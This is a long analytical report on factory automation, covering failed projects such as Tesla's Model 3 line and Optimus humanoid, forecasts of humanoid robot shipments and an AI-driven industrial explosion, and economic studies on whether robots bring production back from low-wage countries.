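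Sewing has proved hard to automate for longer than any of these. Japan's trade ministry funded a large project to automate it in the 1980s, but the project had little effect on how the industry worked. In 2017 the Chinese company Tianyuan Garments announced a plant in Little Rock, Arkansas, where robots from the American company SoftWear Automation would make T-shirts at a labour cost of 33 cents each. Production was due to start in 2018, but the plant never reached the announced volumes.

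The difficulty is mostly technical. A sheet of steel keeps its shape when a robot lifts one corner, while a piece of cotton stretches, folds and sticks to the piece below. Sewbo, another American start-up, showed in 2016 that an ordinary robot arm could sew a T-shirt if someone first stiffened the fabric with a plastic that washes out in water. This solves the handling problem, but stiffening and washing add costs to a product whose labour is already cheap. It also doesn't help much with garments that have different seams.

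### Two attempts at the Fremont plant

NUMMI closed in 2010, and Tesla bought the Fremont plant. In July 2017 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected to build 20,000 Model 3 cars a month there by December, on an unusually automated line. Tesla made about 2,400 in the entire fourth quarter. It had promised to reach 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 but first did so in the last week of June 2018. By then it had removed a complicated conveyor system and added an assembly line in a tent outside, where people did much of the work.

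One robot, meant to place a fibreglass mat on the battery pack, kept failing to pick up the fluffy material. Engineers eventually tested the car without the mat, found that it made no difference and removed the part from the design. In April 2018 Musk called the excessive automation his own mistake and wrote, "Humans are underrated." The constraints were the robots' capability and the attempt to automate the line before its engineers had finished working out the process. Demand was plentiful, since hundreds of thousands of people had paid deposits.

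Tesla is now building its Optimus humanoid in the same plant. Musk has given a series of dates for it.

| When he gave it | Target | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Useful robots at work inside Tesla in 2025, and hopefully high production for other companies in 2026 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, though several thousand was more likely | In January 2026, none was doing useful factory work |
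| By early 2026 | Third version shown in the first quarter of 2026 | Postponed |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk himself admitted that none of Tesla's Optimus robots was doing useful work, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Sina. Production has since begun. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the first robots of volume-production quality left the line by October, but that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue, and that Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. In December he predicted large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

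Problems with the hands are a major reason Tesla has delayed deliveries of its Optimus robot to late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk called them the main hardware issue, because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear. Tesla also has to make the robot last longer than a month, and it is still changing the AI. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks because it doesn't have a large fleet of robots already collecting data, as it does with its cars.

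Tesla's targets are slipping by less than a year each year. In July 2024, its target for deliveries to other companies was about two years away, if "2026" meant the middle of that year. In October 2026 the target was about 14 months away, so Tesla had come about 10 months closer to delivery in 27 months. As with Foxconn's plan, the Fremont line's planned output can be compared with global installations. Its design capacity of a million robots a year is far more than the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025.

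### A factory that does run in the dark

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, has done what many of these companies only planned. Robots have been building other robots at its complex near Mount Fuji since 2001. A 2003 article in the magazine *Business 2.0* reported that they made about 50 a day and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days, with the lights and heating off. FANUC had been running machine tools there overnight with almost no staff since the early 1980s.

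The conditions were unusually favourable. FANUC makes a limited family of products, mostly from rigid metal parts, and designs them so that its own robots can assemble them. It also designs the robots, so engineers who can fix problems work nearby. The plant still employs people for maintenance and some of the fiddlier assembly, such as wiring. They can also prepare material during the day for machines that run at night.

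The unattended plant didn't need learned control either. Its engineers removed the variation instead of building a robot that could cope with it. Most factories can't do this because their customers want many products, buy too few of each, or expect a new design every year. Unattended plants have therefore remained rare, even though one was already working a quarter of a century ago.

### The pattern and how far to trust it

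Forecasts of total robot numbers were wrong by up to about a third, in both directions, but company targets were wrong by much more. Two years after its deadline, Foxconn had 4 percent of the million robots it had planned. Tesla's Model 3 output in the last quarter of 2017 was about an eighth of what Musk had predicted for December alone. Company targets are less reliable because they depend on every step of one new process working and are influenced by when the chief executive wants it finished, while a world total averages over thousands of buyers, some ahead of plan and others behind.

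Many of the failed forecasts underestimated how hard it is to build dexterous hands or handle limp materials. Examples include the date researchers gave for robots doing laundry, Musk's plan to automate the handling of a battery mat, and the hands of Optimus. The next most common obstacle was product variety, which stopped Foxconn and Adidas even where their machines could do the task. The lack of such variety helps explain FANUC's success. Cost was rarely the whole problem, because a robot that can switch products easily also stays in use longer and has more time to pay for itself.

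These cases are not a random sample, however, because journalists write more about spectacular failures than about projects that go to plan. A plant that installs 40 welding robots on schedule gets little attention, yet many of the 5 million robots now in use must have been installed in projects like that. Company targets are also not always sincere estimates. An executive may announce an early date to hurry engineers or attract investors, so the size of the miss partly reflects how much the executive exaggerated.

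Nearly all the failed factories also used robots with fixed programs, which are weakest at handling variety and soft materials. Learned control is meant to solve those problems, so it could break the pattern, but the record can't show whether it will. In April 2025, after nine years of slow progress, robots struggled to finish their first half-marathon. The researchers' forecast for the 5-kilometre race then looked far too optimistic, but within another year a robot ran faster than any human.

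## Current forecasts and what each assumes

The lowest recent forecast is that companies will ship about 40,000 humanoid robots in 2032, and the highest is that they will ship 30 million in 2035. The forecasts differ so much partly because market researchers start from wages and robot prices, people who expect very capable AI start from how quickly factories could copy themselves, and sceptics start from how slowly companies and hardware change.

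Forecasters disagree less about ordinary industrial robots. In 2025 the International Federation of Robotics expected factories to install about 700,000 of them in 2028, which would require installations to grow by only 5 percent a year from their 2025 level.

### How many humanoids there are now

According to the latest count, published by the research firm Counterpoint, companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, compared with 16,000 in 2025.

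Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry committee put shipments from China alone at over 40,000, as Tao and Zhang (2026) reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

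Few of these robots work in factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent went into entertainment, research and recording training data, 13 percent into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehousing and logistics. That makes about 2,900 humanoids for factories in six months, compared with the roughly 300,000 industrial robots that factories install in the same time at the 2025 rate. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops.

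### Market forecasts

Many market forecasts start by estimating how much work robots could take over. The research firm Interact Analysis counted employees in four sectors and judged which jobs a humanoid could do, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* described in April 2025. It judged that humanoids could do roughly four million of the about 15 million jobs in American manufacturing, or 27 percent. Across all sectors and countries, it estimated a potential market of 25 million robots a year.

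Interact Analysis then considered what holds buyers back, including safety rules, battery life, price and dexterity, and forecast sales of just over 40,000 in 2032, less than 0.2 percent of the potential. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the share of the potential that customers will buy, and there is hardly any experience to use in estimating that share.

Roland Berger's forecast depends on full-sized humanoids costing $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. The consultancy models sales of 10 million robots that year in its baseline case and 30 million in its optimistic case. Its component figures imply that half of the 30 million would be small, simple machines costing $8,000 to $10,000. At those prices, the 30 million robots would sell for at most $600 billion in total, which is less than the $750 billion market Roland Berger forecasts.

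Other forecasts fall in between. IDTechEx expects about 1.8 million a year by 2036, with car plants as the main buyers, Malinga reports. Omdia, another research firm, expects nearly 2.6 million by 2035 as robots become cheaper and more capable, according to Gizmochina (2026). IDC expects more than 750,000 by 2030, Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast 1.4 million for 2035, after parts costs fell faster than it had expected. Morgan Stanley's forecast extends furthest, to about a billion humanoids in use by 2050.

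The table shows how fast shipments would have to grow from 54,000 in 2026 to reach each forecast, with two actual growth rates for comparison. Roland Berger's optimistic case, for example, requires growth of about 102 percent a year, since (30,000,000 ÷ 54,000)^(1/9) ≈ 2.02.

| Forecast or record | Units a year | What it depends on | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis (2025) | 40,000 in 2032 | Few customers buy | −5% |
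| IDTechEx (2026) | 1.8 million in 2036 | Car plants keep the robots busy | 42% |
| Goldman Sachs (2024) | 1.4 million in 2035 | Cheaper parts, better AI | 44% |
| Omdia (2026) | 2.6 million in 2035 | Cheaper, more capable robots | 54% |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 10 million in 2035 | Price of $20,000–30,000 | 79% |
| IDC (September 2026) | 750,000 in 2030 | Robots move from laboratories and shows to paid work | 93% |
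| Roland Berger, optimistic | 30 million in 2035 | The same price, faster adoption | 102% |
| *Industrial robots, 2015–2025* | 254,000 to 603,000 | | 9% |
| *Electric cars, 2011–2020* | about 45,000 to 3 million | | about 60% |

If humanoid shipments grew as fast as electric car sales did from a similar starting number, companies would ship about 3.6 million humanoids in 2035, more than Omdia expects and about a third of Roland Berger's baseline. Even that would be an unusual success. Electric cars had large subsidies and did the same job as the cars they replaced, while most humanoids can't yet do the same job as the workers they would replace.

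IDTechEx's forecast requires faster growth than its headline 42 percent a year, because it covers only car making, logistics and homes. If factories and warehouses take the same 18 percent of shipments as in the first half of the year, they will receive about 10,000 humanoids in 2026. Shipments would then have to grow by nearly 70 percent a year to reach the forecast 1.8 million.

Forecasters have recently raised their numbers for humanoid robots. Omdia (2024) forecast 38,000 humanoids for the whole of 2030, a total that companies passed in the first nine months of 2026. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) put the 2030 figure at just over 510,000 in April, and IDC raised it by almost half within about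 five months. The margin of error in these forecasts is at least as large as the revisions.

The low forecasts underestimated total sales of humanoids but may still be right about their use in factories. Interact Analysis doubted that companies would find humanoids useful at work, and most sales since then have been for research, data collection and entertainment. Installations in 2027 will be a better test. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that logistics, manufacturing and car making will account for 72 percent of that year's installations, which looks very unlikely given that their share was 18 percent in early 2026.

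Most of these forecasters, like those who estimate hourly costs, gain commercially if people expect a large market. Interact Analysis has the same incentive but gave the lowest figure.

### Forecasts in which AI speeds up robotics

Another group of forecasters expects AI to improve so much that past growth in robot sales is a poor guide to future growth. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI then directs the conversion of car plants to robot production at a wartime pace.

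Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revises its forecasts every few months. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. By the group's November update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially.

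These milestones concern coding and research. A date for factory work must also allow for the time it takes to design, build and install the robots, which forecasts of an industrial explosion address.

### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is very fast growth that begins once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, divides it into three stages.

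In the first stage, AI directs human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that workers could become twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that twice as many people could do manual work. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. Forethought acknowledges that the size of each gain is uncertain. In American factories, older companies became less productive for years after adopting AI, which suggests that the tripling from better organisation would come slowly.

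In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and in the third, machines assemble materials at the molecular scale. The second stage matters most for factories. Forethought expresses its speed as the robot doubling time, which is how long the robots and the equipment around them take to produce an equal quantity of robots and equipment.

Suppose an industrial complex has 10,000 robots, along with the mines, power stations and machine tools they need. If it can build a complete copy of itself in a year, and each copy can do the same, there are 20,000 robots after one year, 320,000 after five and about 10 million after ten. With a doubling time of eight years, roughly that of industrial robot arms today, there would be only about 24,000 after ten years. The copy has to include everything the complex needs to build the next one. FANUC's plant has used robots to build other robots since 2001,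 but it can't double by itself because it still relies on other companies for materials and on people for some of the work.

Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year with existing physical technology. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and how far natural resources would limit such rapid growth.

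In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses official statistics to reach a similar figure of about a year. The American government publishes tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment it owns. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, extended these tables to include the robots and computer chips needed to replace workers, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow.

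A simplified version shows why the answer is so high. If machinery worth $1 produces $1 of new goods a year, after allowing for wear, an economy that turns all of those goods into more machinery doubles in a year. If it reinvests half, it grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months, which matches Binder's result for that case. Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without more workers to run them.

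Binder expects a delay before this growth starts, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Total output would therefore take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. Annual robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

The calculation is useful because it doesn't depend on new inventions, and Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change it. But it assumes that machines can already do all the work, so it is little help in predicting when they will. Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks has the same limitation. It assumes that the robot works around the clock, as fast as a person who costs $30 an hour, and needs no integration. If integration cost another $30,000 and the robot worked at half speed, it would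 still be an excellent investment, with a payback of 4,000 hours, or about a year on two shifts, excluding upkeep.

Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to it. This is a reply to the common objection that some tasks will resist automation and hold up the rest, and it assumes that people can switch quickly. If the remaining tasks are toolmaking and machine repair, which take years to learn, the shortage would come much sooner.

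### How fast factories could build robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027 and demand suddenly became almost unlimited. They assume that people run the factories, and they leave robots that build robots out of the calculation.

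Past examples give some grounds for expecting a quick conversion. American fighter plane production grew by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and by 180 percent a year during it, as car plants switched to military work. But synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, even with enormous government spending. More recently, Ford converted a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months, and Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière expect a new robot factory to take six to nine months in China if money is no constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries.

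The tightest limit they find is the supply of precision gearboxes, which turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Their typical humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million of this type a year. That is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every one of these gearboxes goes into a humanoid. Roland Berger's baseline of 10 million humanoids a year would need 60 million planetary gearboxes, 20 times present annual output.

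Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. If 3 million robots worked two shifts at half a person's speed, they would do the work of about 3 million people, while more than 400 million people work in manufacturing worldwide. So even with a breakthrough in 2027, people would still do most factory work in 2030.

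Their April estimate that humanoid production was doubling every six months has been close so far, since shipments of 54,000 in 2026 would mean a doubling about every seven months. They warn that this trend is probably unusual, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity. If the trend continued to 2031, production would reach about 75 million humanoids a year.

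### Forecasts in which organisations and hardware set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the economy over decades, because companies have to reorganise before they gain much from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

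Binder argues that a few years' delay in adoption matters little compared with the uncertainty over whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new type of machine. This comparison is more convincing for software than for factories, where a company still has to buy the robot, fit it to the production line and show that it is safe.

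Binder criticises economists for assuming that AI will stop improving. His example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add only about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI could affect, about 20 percent, by the 23 percent that Svanberg's team had found profitable to automate, which left less than 5 percent of all tasks. The 23 percent applied only to vision systems, so the estimate is a poor guide to what capable robots would do.

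Many roboticists doubt that robots will improve as fast as chatbots did. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have nothing comparable to learn from. Generalist's half a million hours of recordings amount to 57 years. If the recordings doubled every year, they would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 11 years. Robots may need much less data, and Goldberg argues that conventional engineering can make them useful enough to collect data while they work.

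Roland Berger is far more cautious about the technology than its sales forecast suggests. From industry interviews, it estimates that software, supply chains and regulation are three to five years behind the hardware, and that robots need another five to ten years before they can operate in unstructured surroundings. It treats the assembly of complex, varied machines as a long-term goal. To reach sales of 10 million humanoids in 2035, manufacturers would therefore have to sell many of them for simpler jobs, where they would compete with existing machines, or for use in homes and services.

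In 2023, in the latest large version of the survey that included laundry and Lego, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap shows how strongly the wording of the questions affected their answers, and neither date is much use for planning a factory.

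### Where the forecasters disagree

The main disagreement is about whether better software will make up for robots' poor hands. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could operate a robot too. He points out that amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. These examples are good evidence that a clever operator can do a lot with crude hardware, but weaker evidence about cost because, as Binder says, remote arms were worthwhile only where a person couldn't go. A hook also gives its wearer some feeling through the pull of its cable, so the amputees' success doesn't fully answer Brooks's argument about touch.

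Forecasters also disagree about whether robots mainly lack data or hardware. If the problem is data, sales could lead to further growth, since every robot sold can record more data. But if robotic hands keep wearing out within a year, more data won't help much. Better hands could also slow production. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and that if other makers follow, each robot could need three times as many gearboxes, though they add that software has often compensated for simple grippers.

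Growth since 2025 supports the more optimistic forecasts about supply chains. But companies are still making only about a tenth of the humanoids that today's gearbox production could support, so they haven't yet reached the supply limit that the forecasts disagree about.

Several things that should be visible by the end of 2028 would help to settle these disputes. The thresholds below are rough.

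| What to look at | Favours fast change | Favours slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new humanoids going to factories and warehouses (18% in early 2026) | More than half | Less than a quarter |
| Work on car assembly lines | Robots fit cable connectors at a worker's pace for months, without remote help | Robots still mostly move parts and boxes |
| General AI models | They run unfamiliar robots well without extra training | Each new job still needs its own recordings |
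| Planetary gearboxes made per year (about 3 million now) | More than 12 million | Fewer than 6 million |
| Industrial robots installed in 2028 | More than a million | About 700,000 or fewer |

The table omits total humanoid shipments because sales to laboratories, shops and theme parks alone could bring them to several hundred thousand. The connector test would be especially informative if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will replace the best AI researchers by 2027. If robots still couldn't plug in a cable at the end of 2028, Binder's claim that cognitive ability carries over to physical work would then look much weaker.

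## Whether robots bring production back from low-wage countries

Forecasts of how many robots factories will buy don't show where those factories will be. To test whether robots bring production back to high-wage countries, economists have mainly checked whether rich countries with more robots import less from poorer ones, and their results conflict.

### A company's choice

Suppose a product takes one hour of labour, which costs $35 at home and $7 abroad. Shipping adds $2, so the foreign product costs $9, leaving out materials. A robot line at home removes 80 percent of the labour and costs $3 per product. The remaining 12 minutes of labour cost $7, for a total of $10. The robots have cut the domestic cost by more than two-thirds, but the company still produces abroad because it is $1 cheaper.

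A $2 tariff raises the foreign cost to $11, so production moves back to the home country. This creates only 200 jobs there for every 1,000 at the foreign plant. Without the robots, the tariff would not bring production back, because making the product by hand at home costs $35.

But the foreign factory can buy robots too.

| Where and how the company produces | No tariff | $2 tariff |
|---|---|---|
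| At home, by hand | $35 | $35 |
| At home, with robots | $10 | $10 |
| Abroad, by hand | $9 | $11 |
| Abroad, with robots | $6.40 | $8.40 |

If both factories pay $3 for the robots, production stays abroad even with the tariff, because the remaining labour still costs $28 an hour more at home. The company will return only if the extra cost of that labour is less than shipping and the tariff combined. For that, the robots would have to remove about 86 percent of the labour with the tariff (28 × 0.14 ≈ 4) and about 93 percent without it. At 93 percent, the domestic plant would employ about 70 people for every 1,000 who used to do the work by hand.

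Foreign factories also use robots. *Have Robots Grounded the Flying Geese?* (Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar, 2019) reports that Adidas moved technology from its Speedfactories to suppliers in Asia, and that Foxconn replaced 60,000 workers in China with robots. *Robots and Export Quality* (DeStefano and Timmis, 2021) finds that robots raise the quality of countries' exports, especially those of developing countries.

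However, robots may cost more to use in a poorer country. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) cites an estimate that integration adds 40 to 150 percent to a robot's price, and argues that companies can find integrators more easily in the United States than in Mexico. In the example with the tariff, production comes home if the robots cost more than $4.60 per product abroad, about 50 percent more than at home. This argument is much weaker for China, which installs more robots than the rest of the world combined.

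*Robots, shoring patterns, and employment* (Dijkstra and Wacker, 2025) gives two examples of how the choice of where to produce depends on how much labour is still needed after automation. Gunter Erfurt of the solar manufacturer Meyer Burger said in 2023 that automation had made labour costs so low that, without subsidies, making a solar module would cost about the same everywhere. Woom, which makes children's bicycles, planned an almost fully automated plant in Poland to bring production back to Europe from Bangladesh. Full automation proved infeasible, and the plant still employs production workers.

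### Why theory leaves the answer open

Even when robots bring some work home, a company can buy more from abroad if lower prices raise its sales. Suppose it sells 1,000 machines a year, each with $100 of foreign parts, so it spends $100,000 abroad. Robots then let it make $30 of the parts in each machine itself, leaving $70 of foreign parts. If sales stay the same, its imports fall to $70,000. If lower prices raise sales to 1,500 machines, its imports rise to $105,000.

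In this case sales have to grow by 43 percent before imports rise. But if the robots only replace the company's own workers, for example by welding frames it already made at home, any growth in sales raises imports. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, modelled both effects in trade between rich and poor countries. Robots help producers in rich countries take back some production from foreign suppliers, but they also help those producers grow and so buy more foreign parts. The model alone can't predict which effect is larger.

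Wages help to determine which workers robots replace. In the model in *Robots, Offshoring, and Welfare* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues), a robot that costs less than a domestic worker but more than a foreign one replaces only domestic workers, so offshored jobs stay abroad. Once robots also become cheaper than foreign workers, companies use them for offshored tasks too. The paper calls this reshoring, a term that assumes the robots are in the rich country.

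When robots take over work that had already moved abroad, domestic workers gain from cheaper goods without losing jobs. They do lose jobs if robots replace them instead, and foreign inputs can also become more expensive because foreign wages rise relative to domestic wages. Offshoring can raise wages abroad until robots are cheaper than foreign workers, so that robots in that industry start replacing foreign workers rather than domestic ones.

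### How economists infer reshoring from imports

Trade statistics record which goods cross a border but not where a company used to make them. Economists therefore often infer reshoring from input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from domestic and foreign suppliers. If the foreign share falls, they may conclude that production has returned from abroad.

Krenz and Strulik (2021), in *Quantifying reshoring at the macro‐level*, proposed a more careful measure, the yearly change in the ratio of domestic to foreign inputs:

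Reshoring = (domestic inputs ÷ foreign inputs this year) − (domestic inputs ÷ foreign inputs last year)

The reshoring measure counts only increases in the ratio of domestic to foreign inputs. In an example from *Does Automation Adoption Drive Reshoring?* (Nguyen, 2023), domestic inputs rise from 3 to 4 while foreign inputs fall from 6 to 5. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so reshoring is 0.3.

The ratio can also rise when no production has returned. If a recession cuts domestic inputs from 3 to 2.7 and foreign inputs from 6 to 4.5, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Krenz and Strulik therefore have a narrower version of the measure that excludes cases in which both kinds of input rise or both fall.

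A company's import share can fall even when the company has not moved any production. Dijkstra and Wacker give the example of a company that makes one product entirely in-house and another with imported parts. If the first product starts to sell better, the company's import share falls.

Measures of offshoring based on imported inputs can also mislead because they leave out finished goods. They don't count a washing machine imported by a shop, since it isn't an input to any domestic factory. If the manufacturer moves assembly to Ohio but keeps buying motors from abroad, imported inputs rise, and the measure can record more offshoring even though assembly has moved back.

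In *The Rise of Innovation-Driven Relocation*, Han and Gao use tables for 2017 to 2023 to separate production that left China for its home country from production that moved to a third country. But these tables describe whole industries, and Dijkstra and Wacker conclude that nobody can measure reshoring meaningfully at that level; at best, the data can be consistent with it.

### Studies that find reshoring or less offshoring

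*Robots, reshoring, and the lot of low-skilled workers* (Krenz, Prettner and Strulik, 2021) provides the most direct support for robot-driven reshoring. It measures reshoring using the ratio of domestic to foreign inputs and compares this measure with the number of robots in different countries and industries. In the 2019 version, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a 3.5 percent increase in the reshoring measure, for example from 0.1 to 0.1035. This does not mean that production rose by 3.5 percent.

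The relationship could run the other way, because a company that brings work home may then buy robots to do it. To reduce this problem, Krenz and colleagues used robot numbers in countries with similar industries to predict each country's own, which lowered the estimate to 2.5 percent. They also found that reshoring was associated with higher pay and employment for high-skilled workers but not for low-skilled ones, and that tariffs increased reshoring. In their model, as described in the World Economic Forum's *Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (2019), better robots bring production back whatever the tariff, while tariffs speed up the return without helping low-skilled workers.

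Dijkstra and Wacker object that Krenz and colleagues compared only industries that were already reshoring by Krenz and colleagues' definition. In Dijkstra and Wacker's data, only about a quarter of industries increased their domestic share of inputs. Robots were associated with a higher domestic share in that quarter and a lower one in the rest. Sorting industries by the outcome would produce much of this pattern even if robots had no effect, so there is good reason to distrust a positive result from the reshoring industries alone.

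Faber studied Mexico, a country that might lose work if production returned to the United States, instead of using input ratios. Faber divided Mexico into local labour markets and estimated how exposed each was to American robots between 1990 and 2015. A market was highly exposed if, in 1990, many of its people worked in export industries that could easily move production between countries and that later bought many robots in the United States. Because American robot purchases might respond to events in Mexico, Faber predicted them from purchases elsewhere.

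Faber estimates that Mexico had about 270,000 fewer jobs by 2015 because of American robots, or roughly 11,000 fewer a year. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of exporting plants fell by similar proportions, which supports the explanation that robots affected Mexico through trade. A loss of this size would require about 5 percent of American robots to compete with Mexican workers.

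Faber acknowledges that the result could reflect companies not opening plants in Mexico that they otherwise would have, rather than moving existing plants back to the United States.

*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) used records of Mexican exports by municipality, industry and destination from 2004 to 2014. It found that one more American robot per 1,000 workers lowered growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. The United States added about half a robot per 1,000 workers over those years, so the actual effect was about half as large. The paper found no overall loss of manufacturing jobs in Mexico, because places where robots could do much of the work lost jobs while other places gained them.

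The disagreement about Mexican jobs may be partly due to the years each study used. Faber started from the industry mix in 1990, before most robots arrived, and covered 25 years. The other team used the mix in 2000 and 2004 and covered ten years. Studies of other countries give Faber some support. Nguyen reports that Kugler and colleagues attributed the loss of 63,000 to 100,000 Colombian jobs between 2011 and 2016 to American robots.

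Bonfiglioli and colleagues used imports of robots and foreign inputs by 66 industries to estimate how exposed 722 American local labour markets were to each between 1990 and 2015. Offshoring grew less in places with more exposure to robots. The researchers estimate that average exposure to robots reduced the share of foreign inputs, which averaged about 5 percent, by about 0.6 percentage points per decade.

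Robots reduced manufacturing employment overall, although the loss was smaller in places with more offshoring, where robots had more foreign work to replace. Bonfiglioli and colleagues also count slower growth in offshoring as reshoring, so a company can be classed as reshoring while it continues to move work abroad.

Kinkel, Jäger and Zanker surveyed 3,313 manufacturers in seven European countries. According to Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar, the survey found that companies with robots were less likely to move production outside Europe. But these companies may also make complicated products that they would want to keep near their engineers anyway, so the finding doesn't show that robots kept production in Europe.

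### Studies that find little reshoring or more trade

The OECD's 2016 report *Reshoring* called the evidence that companies were bringing production home "limited and mixed". According to Dijkstra and Wacker, a 2018 OECD study by De Backer and colleagues found that robots in rich countries had recently slowed offshoring, but found no sign that they led companies to bring jobs back. This fits the Mexican results if most of the lost exports would have come from plants that companies never opened.

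Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers compared industries in rich countries over about two decades and found that robots increased both imports and exports. To separate the effect of robots from other causes, they predicted robot use from a country's wages, the share of each industry's work that robots could do, and the number of robots worldwide, which reflects how cheap robots had become.

In rich countries, a 10 percent rise in robots per worker increased an industry's imports from poorer countries by 6.1 percent and its exports to them by 11.8 percent. Most of the extra imports were parts, which is consistent with growing factories needing more inputs. The rich countries' trade balance with poorer countries therefore improved. This could count as a manufacturing revival if measured by net imports, but suppliers in poorer countries would also get more orders.

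Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar studied where companies from rich countries planned to build new plants. These plans change sooner than trade does, because a company with an existing foreign factory may keep using it for years. Between 2004 and 2015, a 10 percent increase in robots per 1,000 employees was associated with 5.5 percent faster growth in investment in poorer countries.

The positive effect of robots on the growth of foreign investment weakened at higher levels of robot use. One estimate used robot trends in countries with similar incomes to isolate the effect of robots. In about 3 percent of that sample, more robots reduced the growth of foreign investment. In roughly another 25 percent, they still increased it, but by less as their numbers rose. The sample averaged 7.6 robots per 1,000 employees. Western European manufacturers had 26.7 in 2024, so more robots may now reduce foreign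 investment growth in more industries.

Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar couldn't fully separate plants meant to supply rich countries cheaply from those meant to serve local customers, such as a plant in China that sells to Chinese buyers. They also counted announced plants, some of which may never be built.

The effects of robots are clearer in data on individual companies. Nguyen reports that Stapleton and Webb followed 5,840 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that robots increased the companies' imports from lower-income countries and the number of subsidiaries they had there. According to Dijkstra and Wacker, Cilekoglu and colleagues studied Spanish companies from 2006 to 2016 and also found that robots increased purchases from abroad, with no effect on domestic purchases.

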